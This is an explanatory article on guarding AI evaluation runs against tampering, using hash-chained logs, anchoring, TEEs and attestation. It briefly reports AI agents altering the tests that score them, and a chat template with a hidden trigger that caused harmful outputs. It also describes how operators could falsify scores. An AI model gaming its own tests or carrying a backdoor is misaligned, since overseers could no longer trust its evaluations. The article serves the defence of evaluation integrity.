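# Trusted execution environments for protecting AI evaluation runs from tampering

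## Where an evaluation score can be altered

An AI evaluation tests a model using software that gives it a set of tasks, collects its outputs and computes a score. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a feature of some processors that shields a running program from the machine's owner and lets people elsewhere check which program the machine loaded. TEEs matter to evaluation because most people who rely on a score never see the test. Someone else ran it, often on another company's computer, and published the score. Several people along the way could have changed that score, and a TEE stops only some of them.

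*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) points out that researchers use benchmark scores to direct further work and companies use them to decide which model to deploy. Several AI regulations now mandate audits, but according to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), the benchmarks available for them typically give results that outsiders cannot verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites testing by British and US government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed before release. It also notes that people choosing an AI system to license rely partly on assessments by the company that built it. That company is competing on capability, speed and market position while it judges whether its own system is too risky to release, so the party running a test often gains from a good result.

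### One run, its parts and its parties

Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 test questions correctly on a rented cloud server, and its owner publishes a score of 60.0%. Each question is worth 0.2 percentage points. This test size is realistic, since Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts per benchmark in their prototype.

| Part | What it is in the example | Who supplies or controls it |
|---|---|---|
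| Weights | The numbers that training produced and that determine how the model answers | Model owner |
| Inference code | The program that runs a question through the weights and returns an answer | Model owner |
| Questions | 500 questions with their expected answers | Evaluator |
| Evaluation harness | The software that feeds the questions to the model, collects the answers and computes the score | Operator |
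| Grader | The part of the harness that marks each answer right or wrong | Evaluator writes the rules, operator runs them |
| Log | A file with every question, answer and mark, and the total | Operator |
| Published figure | 60.0% | Whoever announces it |

The model owner is the organisation that holds the weights. The evaluator supplies the questions and the grading rules. The operator runs the harness and controls its software settings. The host is the underlying machine and the people and programs that administer it. Here, a cloud company owns the machine. The reader of the score, who may be a customer, an insurer or a regulator, sees only the published figure. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. A company that tests its own model is both model owner and operator, and if it also wrote the questions, it is the evaluator too.

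The example uses a rented server because the model owner and the evaluator each have something to keep from the other. If the evaluator sends its questions to the model owner's ordinary online service, the owner receives them in plain text, and they may end up in the next model's training data, by accident or otherwise. If the owner instead hands over the weights, it gives up an expensive asset that others could misuse. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Using a machine that belongs to neither side is a way around this, but it adds a third party, the host.

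The operator usually rents a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system (the "guest"). One physical machine can run many of them. A program called the hypervisor starts and stops the virtual machines and divides the real processor and memory among them. It runs beneath everything the operator installs, and the cloud company controls it.

The model under test could also alter its score if the task is to write software instead of answering questions, because it then acts as an agent that runs commands and changes files. Operators put such an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from files, networks and other resources it has no permission to use. Even so, Houlamy and colleagues document that some agents have changed the tests or code used to score them. A sandbox protects the rest of the system from the program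 inside it, whereas a TEE protects the program inside it from the rest of the system.

### Before, during and after the run

The simplest way to change the score before the run is to test a different model. The model owner trains a variant that is unusually good at this kind of question and supplies its weights for the test. The variant gets 340 right and the owner publishes 68.0%, but customers receive the ordinary model, which would have got 300. The questions, grader and log are all unaltered. In a similar case, Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

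A model owner can also gain if its model has already seen the questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models were trained on leaked benchmark data. They also cite a laboratory that entered 27 private variants in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best. The published score is higher than a single entry would have received on average, even though no one falsified a record. Before the run, the operator can load a grader that accepts nearly correct answers. An evaluator with a stake in the outcome could pick easier questions.

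The host has the best opportunity to alter the score during the run. Suppose question 212 is multiple choice, the model answers B, and the expected answer is C. Both letters are briefly in the server's memory before the grader compares them, and a program on the host replaces the B with C. The grader, working correctly, then marks the answer right, and the harness records C in the log. After 25 such changes, the model has 325 right answers and a score of 65.0%, and the log is internally consistent.

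An ordinary virtual machine does not prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that in conventional virtualisation the hypervisor can read and write all of the guest's memory and its registers (the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in current use). It can also pause the guest, copy its state and resume it, or control the devices through which the guest receives data. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) similarly says that cloud customers usually trust the provider's privileged software, which may access their memory and the state of their running programs. Cloud companies restrain their staff with background checks, access audits and divided networks, but Asad and colleagues class these as administrative controls, which do not remove the technical ability to access a guest.

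A dishonest host could run a different program and return invented results, without having to find the right bytes to change. Trask and colleagues raise this possibility but call the untrustworthy provider a theoretical problem. Asad and colleagues likewise treat the hostile hypervisor as a worst case for designers and do not accuse any cloud company. The evidence for the two kinds of cheating is therefore uneven, because there is a named example of substitution by a model owner, while the case against the host rests on what the host is able to do. The host here includes an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor and an employee acting alone, so trusting the cloud company's management does not fully remove the risk.

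An operator can change a score after the run by editing the log file. Inspect, an evaluation harness published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, produces a log containing the model's name, the settings, the totals, and the input, output, expected answer and score for every question. UK AISI's documentation page *Log Files* describes a function, `edit_score()`, that changes the score of a single question and recomputes the totals. This is useful for correcting grading errors, and the function keeps the old score in a history, where the editor can add a name and a reason. But the page also shows how to read a log into memory, change any part of it and write it back without using that function. The history is part of the same file, so it can be altered too. On a 500-question test, an operator could mark 30 wrong answers as right, raise the total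 from 300 to 330 and publish 66.0% instead of 60.0%. Anyone else with permission to write to the file could do the same, as could the host while the file is on the rented server's disk. Whoever announces the result could also report a false figure without editing the log, but anyone who obtained the log could see that the figures didn't match.

Editing the log of an interrupted run can alter the results of its retry. If the example run fails at question 400, Inspect can retry it and will try to reuse the completed questions from the failed attempt's log. An edit to that log then enters the new run as if the model had produced it. The retry also runs code named in the log, including scorers, and UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust.

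The US standards agency NIST defines tampering in its glossary of security terms as an intentional and unauthorised act, so not every edit qualifies. An operator normally has the right to change files on its own system. Whether the 30 altered marks are a correction or a fraud therefore depends on what the parties agreed beforehand about who may change what, and on whether the operator tells the reader about the change.

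Readers are unlikely to spot any of this from the figures alone. With 500 questions and a true success rate of 60%, chance variation in which questions are picked gives the score a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If a sceptic tests the same model on 500 fresh questions of the same kind, the second score has a similar error, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The host's 25 altered answers raised the score by 5 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which might make the sceptic suspicious but wouldn't prove tampering. Repeating the original questions on the original weights would be a more sensitive check, but few outsiders can obtain either.

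### Tamper evidence and tamper prevention

The edit to the finished log is the easiest of these changes to expose, using a hash. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different hash. For a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the operator computes the log's hash as soon as the run ends and sends it to the evaluator, the evaluator can detect a later change to the 30 marks by hashing the file again and comparing the two strings.

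If the evaluator keeps a hash of the recorded marks, people can detect a later change to them. This property is called tamper evidence. The hash does not prevent the change or restore the old marks, and it is useless if the editor can also replace the evaluator's copy of the hash. A hash chain applies the same idea to log entries written during the run, with each entry including the hash of the one before it.

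Hashing the log would not reveal that the host wrote C over B. The false letter was in memory before the harness wrote the log entry, so the operator hashes a log that already contains 325 right answers. When the evaluator checks the log a month later, the hash matches. A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not how its contents got there.

The run needs tamper prevention against that change. Tamper prevention is a property of a running system that stops the excluded party from making the change at all. In the example, the host must be unable to replace the model's B with a C.

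Ordinary encryption can protect the questions on their way to the server and on its disk, but not while the grader is running, because the grader has to compare unencrypted answer letters. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read and change the memory that holds those letters and the encryption keys.

Digital signatures have the same problem. A harness could sign its log with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key could then check that the key's holder signed exactly that log. But Asad and colleagues list extracting keys from memory among the things a hypervisor can do to an ordinary guest, and a host that has the harness's private key can sign any log.

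A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the host's access to the guest's memory. In AMD's version, which Asad and colleagues describe, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and hardware checks catch attempts to swap, replay or remap the contents. If the host interferes, the guest gets a fault instead of altered data. The host can still switch the machine off, which leaves no score, but it is not supposed to be able to change a score from 300 to 325.

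A TEE prevents the host from tampering with the run, but it doesn't stop a model owner from supplying a specially tuned variant or an operator from loading a lenient grader. To detect these substitutions, outsiders depend on attestation, a signed statement of what the machine loaded, and on somebody comparing it with what the parties had agreed to load. The TEE also protects only what is inside it. Once the finished log leaves, the operator can again change 30 marks and announce 66.0%. A signature reveals the edit if the harness made it during the run, with a key that neither the host nor the operator could read.

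## Recording a run so that later changes show

An operator can change wrong answers to right ones in a finished log without being detected if nobody else holds anything to compare it with. Hashes make such changes detectable with little computation, if someone computes them early and keeps at least one out of the operator's reach. The usual method starts with a list of hashes for everything that goes into the run. The harness then writes its log as a hash chain, often with a secret key or a signature, and sends the last hash to an outside party.

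### A manifest of what goes into the run

A manifest is a list of files and settings with a hash for each. For the example run, it would cover the weights, the inference code, the harness with its grader, and the 500 questions with their expected answers. It should also cover settings that can change the score even when the files stay the same, such as the system prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the chat template (the fixed text around each question).

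The parties agree on the manifest before the run. The model owner hashes the weights and the evaluator hashes the questions, so neither has to show the other the contents. If a customer later receives weights with a different hash, those weights are not the ones that were tested. This check would expose the specially tuned variant, but customers who use the model through an online service can't make it because they don't have the weights.

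A hash hides a long file but not a short, predictable one. If the evaluator published a separate hash for each answer letter, anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which matched. Adding a long random string to each item before hashing it prevents this. A hash also depends on the exact bytes of a file, so an honest record can look altered if the same settings appear in a different order. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) build hash-linked records for hardware benchmarks. They sort the fields, strip the spacing and write every number in one standard form before hashing.

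### Linking the entries of the log

The answers and marks only come into being during the run, so they go into the log. A hash chain ties the log's entries together. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, gives the formula as

h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1})

where r_i is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Since each hash goes into the next one, the last hash depends on every record in the log.

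The idea of linking each record to the one before it comes from work on dating documents. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes ways to certify when a file was created or last changed. In one version, a client sends a document's hash to a time-stamping service, which includes information about the previous certificate in each new one. The paper calls back-dating infeasible even with the service's collusion, because the service would have to redo later certificates that other clients already hold. An evaluation log links its entries in the same way, but a single operator usually holds all of them, so the log lacks the protection that other clients provide.

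*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps such a log for AI development. The library attaches to common training and serving tools, writes one record per line to a text file, and starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS". A checking function recomputes the chain and returns the position of the first mismatch. The library is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no tampering trials or timings for it.

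Suppose the harness in the example writes only five entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters instead of the 64 in a SHA-256 hash.

| Entry | Record | Hash in the original log | Hash in the rebuilt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run opened: 500 questions, hash of the manifest | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Questions 1–200: 130 correct | b940 | b940 |
| 3 | Questions 201–400: 122 correct (162 after the edit) | 2fd8 | e615 |
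| 4 | Questions 401–500: 48 correct | 91ab | 03c7 |
| 5 | Run closed | d46e | 58f2 |

The three batches add up to 300 correct answers, or 60.0%. After the run, the operator changes 122 to 162 in entry 3, which raises the total to 340, or 68.0%. Anyone checking the log now computes e615 for entry 3, finds 2fd8 in the file, and knows that the entry has changed.

The operator can overwrite 2fd8 with e615. Entry 3 then passes, but entry 4 fails, because the harness computed its hash from 2fd8. Correcting entry 4 moves the failure to entry 5. Once the operator corrects entry 5 too, every entry passes. The rebuilt log is as consistent as the original and gives a score of 68.0%.

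An operator needs no special skill to rebuild the chain, since the formula is public and the operator has all the records. Rebuilding is also fast. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes another Python library for chaining the steps of AI-assisted work, reports that recording took 22.42 microseconds per event on one processor core, against 0.24 for a plain list without hashes. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. The recording delay is too short to notice in normal use, because a model typically needs tens or hundreds of milliseconds to produce an answer. But at that speed, a dishonest operator could rewrite a 500-entry chain in about 11 milliseconds.

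Nakrani also ran 2,000 tampering trials, divided equally among edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events. The check detected every one, as the formula predicts when the editor leaves the later hashes unchanged. The trials did not include a rebuild, and Nakrani states that the library cannot detect one by itself.

Two other papers on agent evaluation describe the same limit. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) tests AI agents that manage investment portfolios, and chains together hashes of what the agent saw and decided in each round. All the runs passed the check, but Qu and Chen note that it would not expose someone who replaced the whole store and recomputed the chain. dos Santos distinguishes a "local" adversary, who can edit the log's files, from a "full-rewrite" adversary, who can recompute the chain. The operator of an evaluation can normally recompute the chain. So if nobody else holds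 the last hash, a successful check is good evidence against accidents and clumsy edits, but almost none against tampering by the operator.

### Keys and signatures

A secret key stops people who don't have it from rebuilding the chain. The HMAC function combines a record with the key to produce a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses HMAC for a log of human decisions about AI agents that have halted. Each entry's code is computed from its position, its content and the previous entry's code.

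Fernandez tampered with 10-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each. The first four were changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping the first two entries and replacing a code with random characters. The fifth was forging the first entry's code and copying it into the second entry, so that the link between them still looked intact. The check caught all 500 attempts. An attacker can rebuild an unkeyed chain undetected by continuing the fifth method to the end of the log, but the method failed here because the forger did not know the key. Fernandez did not test a rebuild by someone who knew the key. In an evaluation, the key is usually in the operator's own harness, so a keyed chain protects the log from someone who gets hold of the stored file but not from the operator.

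An intruder who takes over the whole logging machine gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a conference paper from 1998, limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. If A_j is the key for entry j, the next key is

A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j)

and the machine erases A_j as soon as it has computed A_{j+1}. Nobody knows a practical way to run a hash function backwards. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 therefore finds the key for entry 4 and cannot work out the earlier ones. A trusted machine elsewhere has known the starting key since before the first entry, so it can derive all the keys and check the whole log.

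This protects only entries made before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect later entries, since the machine will then log whatever the intruder wants. Their scheme also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. An operator who plans to cheat can copy the starting key before the run and rebuild the log later with the right keys. The scheme therefore suits an honest operator who fears a break-in, but is much weaker for an evaluator who distrusts the operator. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, replied on a mailing list to an email in which Kelsey gave essentially this caveat, that the logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

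With HMAC, anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. Digital signatures avoid this because readers check entries with a public key, which can't be used to forge them. In the same email, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the 1998 scheme to signatures and calls the result far more practical. The operator can still rebuild the log and sign it, but a reader who kept the original will then have two conflicting logs with valid signatures from the same key, which the operator will find hard to explain.

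### Anchoring the last hash

The reader needs to keep only the original log's last hash to detect a later change. Anchoring means placing that hash where the log's keeper cannot change it. In the example, the harness sends d46e to the evaluator when the run closes. A month later, the operator presents the rebuilt log. Every entry passes the check, but the last hash is 58f2, so the evaluator knows this is not the log the harness closed.

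The mismatch does not show which entry the operator changed, because the rebuilt log is consistent throughout. More anchors narrow the search. If the evaluator had also received b940 after the first batch of questions, it would know that entries 1 and 2 are original and that the change is in entry 3 or later. Dos Santos therefore asks for periodic anchoring, which can use an outside signature, a trusted time-stamp, write-once storage or a public log.

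Sending the hash to the evaluator is the simplest choice, but it won't satisfy a reader who suspects the evaluator and the operator of colluding. A time-stamping service or a public log adds a party with less at stake. Haber and Stornetta summarize their scheme in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* and say that its security depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. An anchor is worthless if it is gone by the time of the dispute, or if its keeper shows different values to different people.

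Public logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, which is easier to check than a chain. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To confirm that an entry belongs to a 500-entry log, a reader needs that entry, the root and about nine other hashes. Alpay and Başaran use such a tree so that readers can check a single benchmark figure. In an evaluation with secret questions, a tree would let the evaluator show a regulator question 212 and prove that it was in the test, without revealing the other 499. Dos Santos's sources on public logs include a 2009 paper by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their version, the history tree, also lets the log's keeper prove that today's log contains last week's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

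An anchor exposes only changes made to the log after the anchor arrives. If the run ends at noon and the operator sends the hash at six, someone has six hours to rebuild the log undetected. Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency of reports to the trusted party as an engineering choice, with more frequent reports if a takeover of the machine is more likely. With a fast, reliable connection that is always open, they would send out each encrypted entry as the machine creates it. A rented cloud server generally has such a connection, so there is little reason to send only one hash at the end of an evaluation.

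None of the five systems described so far has working anchoring. Dos Santos's own harness, NeuroSploit, directs AI agents that search for security flaws. Its chain passes its tests for altered, removed and reordered records, but its anchoring exists only as a design. Nakrani leaves anchoring to future work. Anyone who installs one of these libraries for an evaluation therefore has to add anchoring, the most important step, themselves, although an email to the evaluator may be enough.

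### Entries missing from the end

An operator can delete entries from the end of a log without recomputing any hashes. In the example, the model did badly on the last batch, with 48 right answers out of 100. If the operator deletes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three entries show 252 right answers out of 400, or 63.0%. They still pass every check, because no hash depends on later entries.

A chain on its own reveals missing log entries only at the start or in the middle. Nakrani attributes the detection of deleted events to the broken link with the event that follows, and no event follows the last one. Fernandez's deletion trials removed a middle entry, not one at the end. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that check alone would miss entries removed from the end.

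An anchored final hash exposes the cut, since the shortened log ends in 2fd8 instead of d46e. An opening entry that records the planned total of 500 questions also exposes it, as long as the evaluator received that entry's hash at the start. Schneier and Kelsey add a closing entry, after which the machine erases the current key. Someone who later removes entries 4 and 5 cannot write a valid closing entry after entry 3, because the key for that position no longer exists.

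A missing closing entry does not prove cheating, because a run that crashed at question 400 would leave the same three entries. The evaluator can tell that the record is incomplete and has to ask why. If the operator deletes a run's entire log, an anchored opening entry still shows that the run was started, which matters if the operator hopes to publish only the best of several runs. Cryptography cannot prevent the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing it takes a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

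### What a manifest reveals that outputs don't

Anchoring secures the manifest along with the rest of the log. The manifest might be unnecessary, though, if a good enough judge could notice from the answers that someone had changed the system. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* with a benchmark called DIB-Bench. They divided an AI system into six components: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the document retrieval, the software libraries, and a final step that edits the generated text. They then made six altered versions, each with one component changed. They ran the original and the altered versions on 120 synthetic tasks each, using three pairs of models and three random seeds per pair, which gave 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 scored examples.

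| What did the checking | Accepted from the original system | Accepted from altered systems (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, standard version | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Fixed rules, strict version | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Comparison of manifest hashes | 100% | 0% |

The hash comparison also identified the changed component every time.

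The judges did less badly than their results suggest, because they were marking whether an answer was acceptable, and most of the alterations left most answers acceptable. The change to the software libraries affected only their recorded description, so there was nothing to notice in the outputs. When the final step edited the text, GPT-5-nano accepted 77.4% of outputs. In a fairer test, GPT-5-nano was told to look for signs that the system was departing from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of outputs from the original system and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. The claim in the paper's title, that stronger judges see no more, is based on only a few judges, the strongest of which is a small model. That claim is less secure than the finding that all of them missed most alterations.

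Su and colleagues also prove a limit on any judge's advantage, which is the probability that it raises the alarm on the altered system minus the probability that it does so on the original. After N independent samples, the advantage is at most Nε, where ε is the average difference between the two systems' output distributions on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.0001 and 500 questions, the limit is 0.05, so a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of original systems can catch at most 10% of altered ones. No number of questions helps if ε is zero, but enough questions will expose the change when ε is larger. Some swaps are easy to detect. For example, under the strict rules, a model less than a quarter of the declared model's size had only 38.3% of its answers accepted.

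Substituting another model can also improve the score, and this case matters most for a dishonest evaluation. In one pair, the standard rules accepted 92.8% of answers from the declared model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 100% from its substitute, Qwen2.5-7B, so the answers alone would have given a reader no reason to object.

The hashes achieved a perfect result in the main study partly because every alteration touched a component that the manifest listed. Su and colleagues also tested two changes that the manifest did not cover. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of the outputs, but the manifest still matched. The second change hid an instruction in the chat template. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary tasks, but gave harmful outputs on 86.2% of 58 prompts that contained a trigger. Conversely, a harmless rewording of the system prompt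 broke the match although it changed no decisions. An evaluator should therefore publish what its manifest covers and ask the operator to explain any mismatch.

### Records that were false when written

A hash makes later changes to a record detectable, but it is not evidence that the record was true in the first place. Suppose the operator's disk holds both the ordinary model, which all parties approved, and a variant tuned for this kind of question. The operator hashes the ordinary model's file and records the hash in the manifest, then loads the variant and runs the test. The variant answers 340 questions correctly. The harness records this in a chain, signs it and sends the last hash to the evaluator within a second, and nobody changes the log afterward. The manifest matches the approved one, and the chain, signature and anchor are all valid, but the 68.0% score came from the variant,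 which no customer will receive.

The designers of these systems know that a harness can write a false record. Nakrani lists honest recording among the library's assumptions, and Su and colleagues did not test adversaries who forge the manifest. A stronger hash function or more frequent anchoring would not expose a false record, because nothing changes after the harness writes it.

One possible remedy is to check the computation itself. Alpay and Başaran check a matrix product C = AB, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation, by choosing a random vector x and testing whether A(Bx) equals Cx, within a tolerance for rounding. This takes far less computation than repeating the product, and with k such vectors the probability of missing a wrong result is at most 2^−k. But the checker needs the matrices, which for a proprietary model include weights the owner wants to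 keep secret. Alpay and Başaran also conclude that their records need support from trusted hardware to withstand an attacker with privileged access to the machine.

Even if the evaluator supplies the hashing program, the operator of an ordinary server can defeat the check. The program reads the file through the operator's system, which can give it the approved weights while giving the variant to the inference code. The hash has to come from something the operator cannot control, and it has to cover the software the machine actually loads. The hardware measurement in a TEE is meant to meet both requirements.

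## How a trusted execution environment protects a run and proves what was loaded

A trusted execution environment combines isolation with attestation. Isolation keeps the host out of the running program's memory, which prevents it from changing the model's answer to question 212 from B to C there. Attestation is the processor's signed statement of what the machine loaded. Like a hash, it is evidence and does not prevent tampering by itself. But it comes from hardware that the operator does not control, and it is available before the run. A model owner can therefore refuse to send its weights, or an evaluator its questions, if the machine has loaded the wrong software.

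Isolation and attestation are of little use without each other. Isolation alone would protect a harness that falsifies results just as it would a sound one, and outsiders could not tell whether the run took place in a TEE. With attestation but no isolation, the host could change the program right after the processor signed the statement of what was loaded.

### Keeping the host out of the run's memory

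In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a separate processor sits on the same chip as the main cores. Asad and colleagues describe how this Secure Processor generates a new key for each protected virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that all data passes through to and from memory. The data is readable inside the chip and encrypted in the memory outside it. The hypervisor runs on the main cores and cannot read the key. When the hypervisor interrupts a protected virtual machine, the hardware first encrypts the contents of that virtual machine's registers.

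Encryption alone would hide the memory's contents but not protect them from changes. Suppose the harness stores each answer letter at the same memory address, and the model answers C to question 211 and B to question 212. Without the key, the host can still copy the encrypted block after question 211 and write it back over the new one after question 212. The grader then reads C, the expected answer to question 212, and marks it right.

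SEV-SNP blocks this replay with a table that records, for each 4-kilobyte block of memory (a page), which virtual machine owns it, its address in that machine's memory, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table before the hypervisor can write to a page, so the hypervisor can't put the old block back. The hypervisor also controls which page each address leads to, so it could instead point the address at a different page. But only the virtual machine can mark a page as accepted, and any reassignment by the hypervisor removes the mark. The virtual machine then gets a fault the next time it uses the address, and properly written software shuts down.

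Intel's equivalent, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), allows the host's write but detects it afterwards. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that a write from outside clears a marker bit stored with the data. When the guest next reads that data, the missing marker makes the processor stop the virtual machine permanently. If the host tries to read protected memory, it gets zeros. An optional mode adds a 28-bit check code to each block, which also exposes changes made directly to the memory chips. An attacker with physical access can still restore an old block together with its code. In both companies' designs, a host that interferes through software can ruin the run but cannot make it produce a false score.

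Isolation covers only the protected memory. Disks and network cards normally exchange data with the guest through shared memory, which the host can read and change, so the harness has to encrypt whatever it sends out. The host also decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets. For this reason, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) excludes availability from the security objectives, and Asad and colleagues do the same for SEV-SNP.

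Isolation also does not restrain the operator, who chooses the software that runs inside. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote-login service left switched on, which would let an administrator change the code after the machine had signed its report. The software therefore must not allow such access. In their set-up, the party that rents and starts the machine has only one privilege that the other party lacks, the ability to turn it off. The other party can rely on this limit only if it knows exactly which software the machine loaded.

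### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on a secret that the chip maker puts into each chip at the factory by setting tiny fuses. In AMD's design, the Secure Processor derives a private signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs below any operating system. Asad and colleagues explain that a chip has a different key for each firmware version, so a machine with outdated firmware should not be able to sign as an up-to-date one. Attestation is reliable only if the secret stays in the chip, and researchers have extracted it from one generation of AMD processors.

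A signature is useful only if the reader knows that the key belongs to a real chip. AMD therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement of whose key it is, for each chip's public key. It signs these certificates with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key. The reader follows the chain from the report back to the root, then checks the root against a trustworthy copy of AMD's root certificate. Asad and colleagues recommend storing that copy in the checking software, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one if the software downloaded it for every check. Intel's chain has an extra link. Intel certifies a key for the machine, and that key certifies a second key, which an Intel program called the Quoting Enclave uses to sign the reports.

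**Measuring the software.** A measurement is a hash of software as it is loaded into a TEE. The Secure Processor computes it page by page while it builds the virtual machine:

D_i = SHA-384(D_{i−1}, hash of page i, its address, its type, its permissions)

This is the hash chain of the evaluation log applied to software, except that the processor computes it instead of the operator's harness.

*SoK*, a survey of cloud services (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), notes that on SEV-SNP the measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the guest's operating system. The operator could then load any operating system and harness without changing the measurement. Measured direct boot closes part of this gap. It places hashes of the operating system's kernel, its start-up files and its start-up options in the firmware before measurement, and the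 firmware checks each item against its hash. Files on a disk that the guest opens later are still outside the measurement. One remedy is to include a single hash for the whole disk in the measured options and have the kernel check every block it reads.

TDX uses five registers for measurements. One holds the hash of the virtual firmware and is final before the guest starts. The other four begin at zero, and the guest's software adds to them as it loads more components:

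R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ v)

where v is the hash of the new component. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so the firmware hashes the kernel and the kernel hashes the harness. A harness with a lenient grader finds its own hash already in the register when it starts. It can add further values, but it can't remove that one.

Model weights and evaluation questions are secret, and the weights are large, so they usually enter the TEE after it has started. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, software inside the TEE decrypts the model, audit code and dataset, hashes them, and includes the hashes in an attestation along with the result. This exposes an operator who hashes the approved model's file but runs a tuned variant, because the processor measures the harness to identify it, and the harness can hash the weights in protected memory and run that same copy.

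An attestation report contains the measurements, the firmware versions, the virtual machine's settings and 64 bytes that the guest supplies. The processor signs the whole report, except on Intel machines, where the Quoting Enclave does. The guest's 64 bytes are usually hashes that show the report is fresh and tie it to a key.

The operator could keep a report from an honest run and present it again for a dishonest one. The evaluator prevents this by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, and checking that the new report contains it. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* likewise explains that including a nonce shows the report came from a live machine.

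A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine. The operator could run the approved software in a real TEE, forward the evaluator's request to it, and return the valid report while collecting the questions on an ordinary server. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a report describes an environment, and something else must tie that environment to the endpoint that receives the data. The harness usually solves this by creating a key pair inside the TEE and putting a hash of the public key in the report. The evaluator encrypts the questions with that public key, so only the software described in the report can decrypt them.

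A key created this way can also protect the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that software in the TEE sign a bundle containing the hashes of the input and output, the output itself, the measurement and a timestamp. The operator cannot change a score in the bundle and sign it again, because the private key never leaves the TEE.

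A valid signature on the report shows that a genuine chip issued it, but the report could describe a dishonest harness. The recipient has to compare the contents with the expected values and act on any difference. Cheng and colleagues describe a way to automate this, in which a server run by the customer holds the key to an encrypted disk and releases it only to a virtual machine whose report matches. A model owner could likewise withhold the key to its weights until the report matches.

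AMD also offers a check at launch. The virtual machine's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor starts the machine only if its measurement matches. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that none of the SEV-SNP services they examined at Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud let customers supply a signed measurement, so evaluators using those services had to check the report themselves.

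### Why a measurement needs a reproducible build

A SHA-384 measurement is a string of 96 characters, and nobody can tell from it what the software does. If the operator supplies both the harness and the expected value, a match shows only that the operator loaded the harness it said it would load, even if that harness contains a lenient grader. The evaluator needs an expected value that comes from source code it has read. It can get one by compiling that code and measuring the result, as long as the build process produces exactly the same file for everyone. Many build processes don't, because they insert the current time, a folder name or a random identifier, any of which changes the hash.

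Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 TEE deployments. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the source code, a reference to compare with, or either one. The researchers reproduced 10 of the remaining 27, three of them only after the developers provided unpublished details. They therefore could not connect the measurement to the source code in 105 cases, or 91%.

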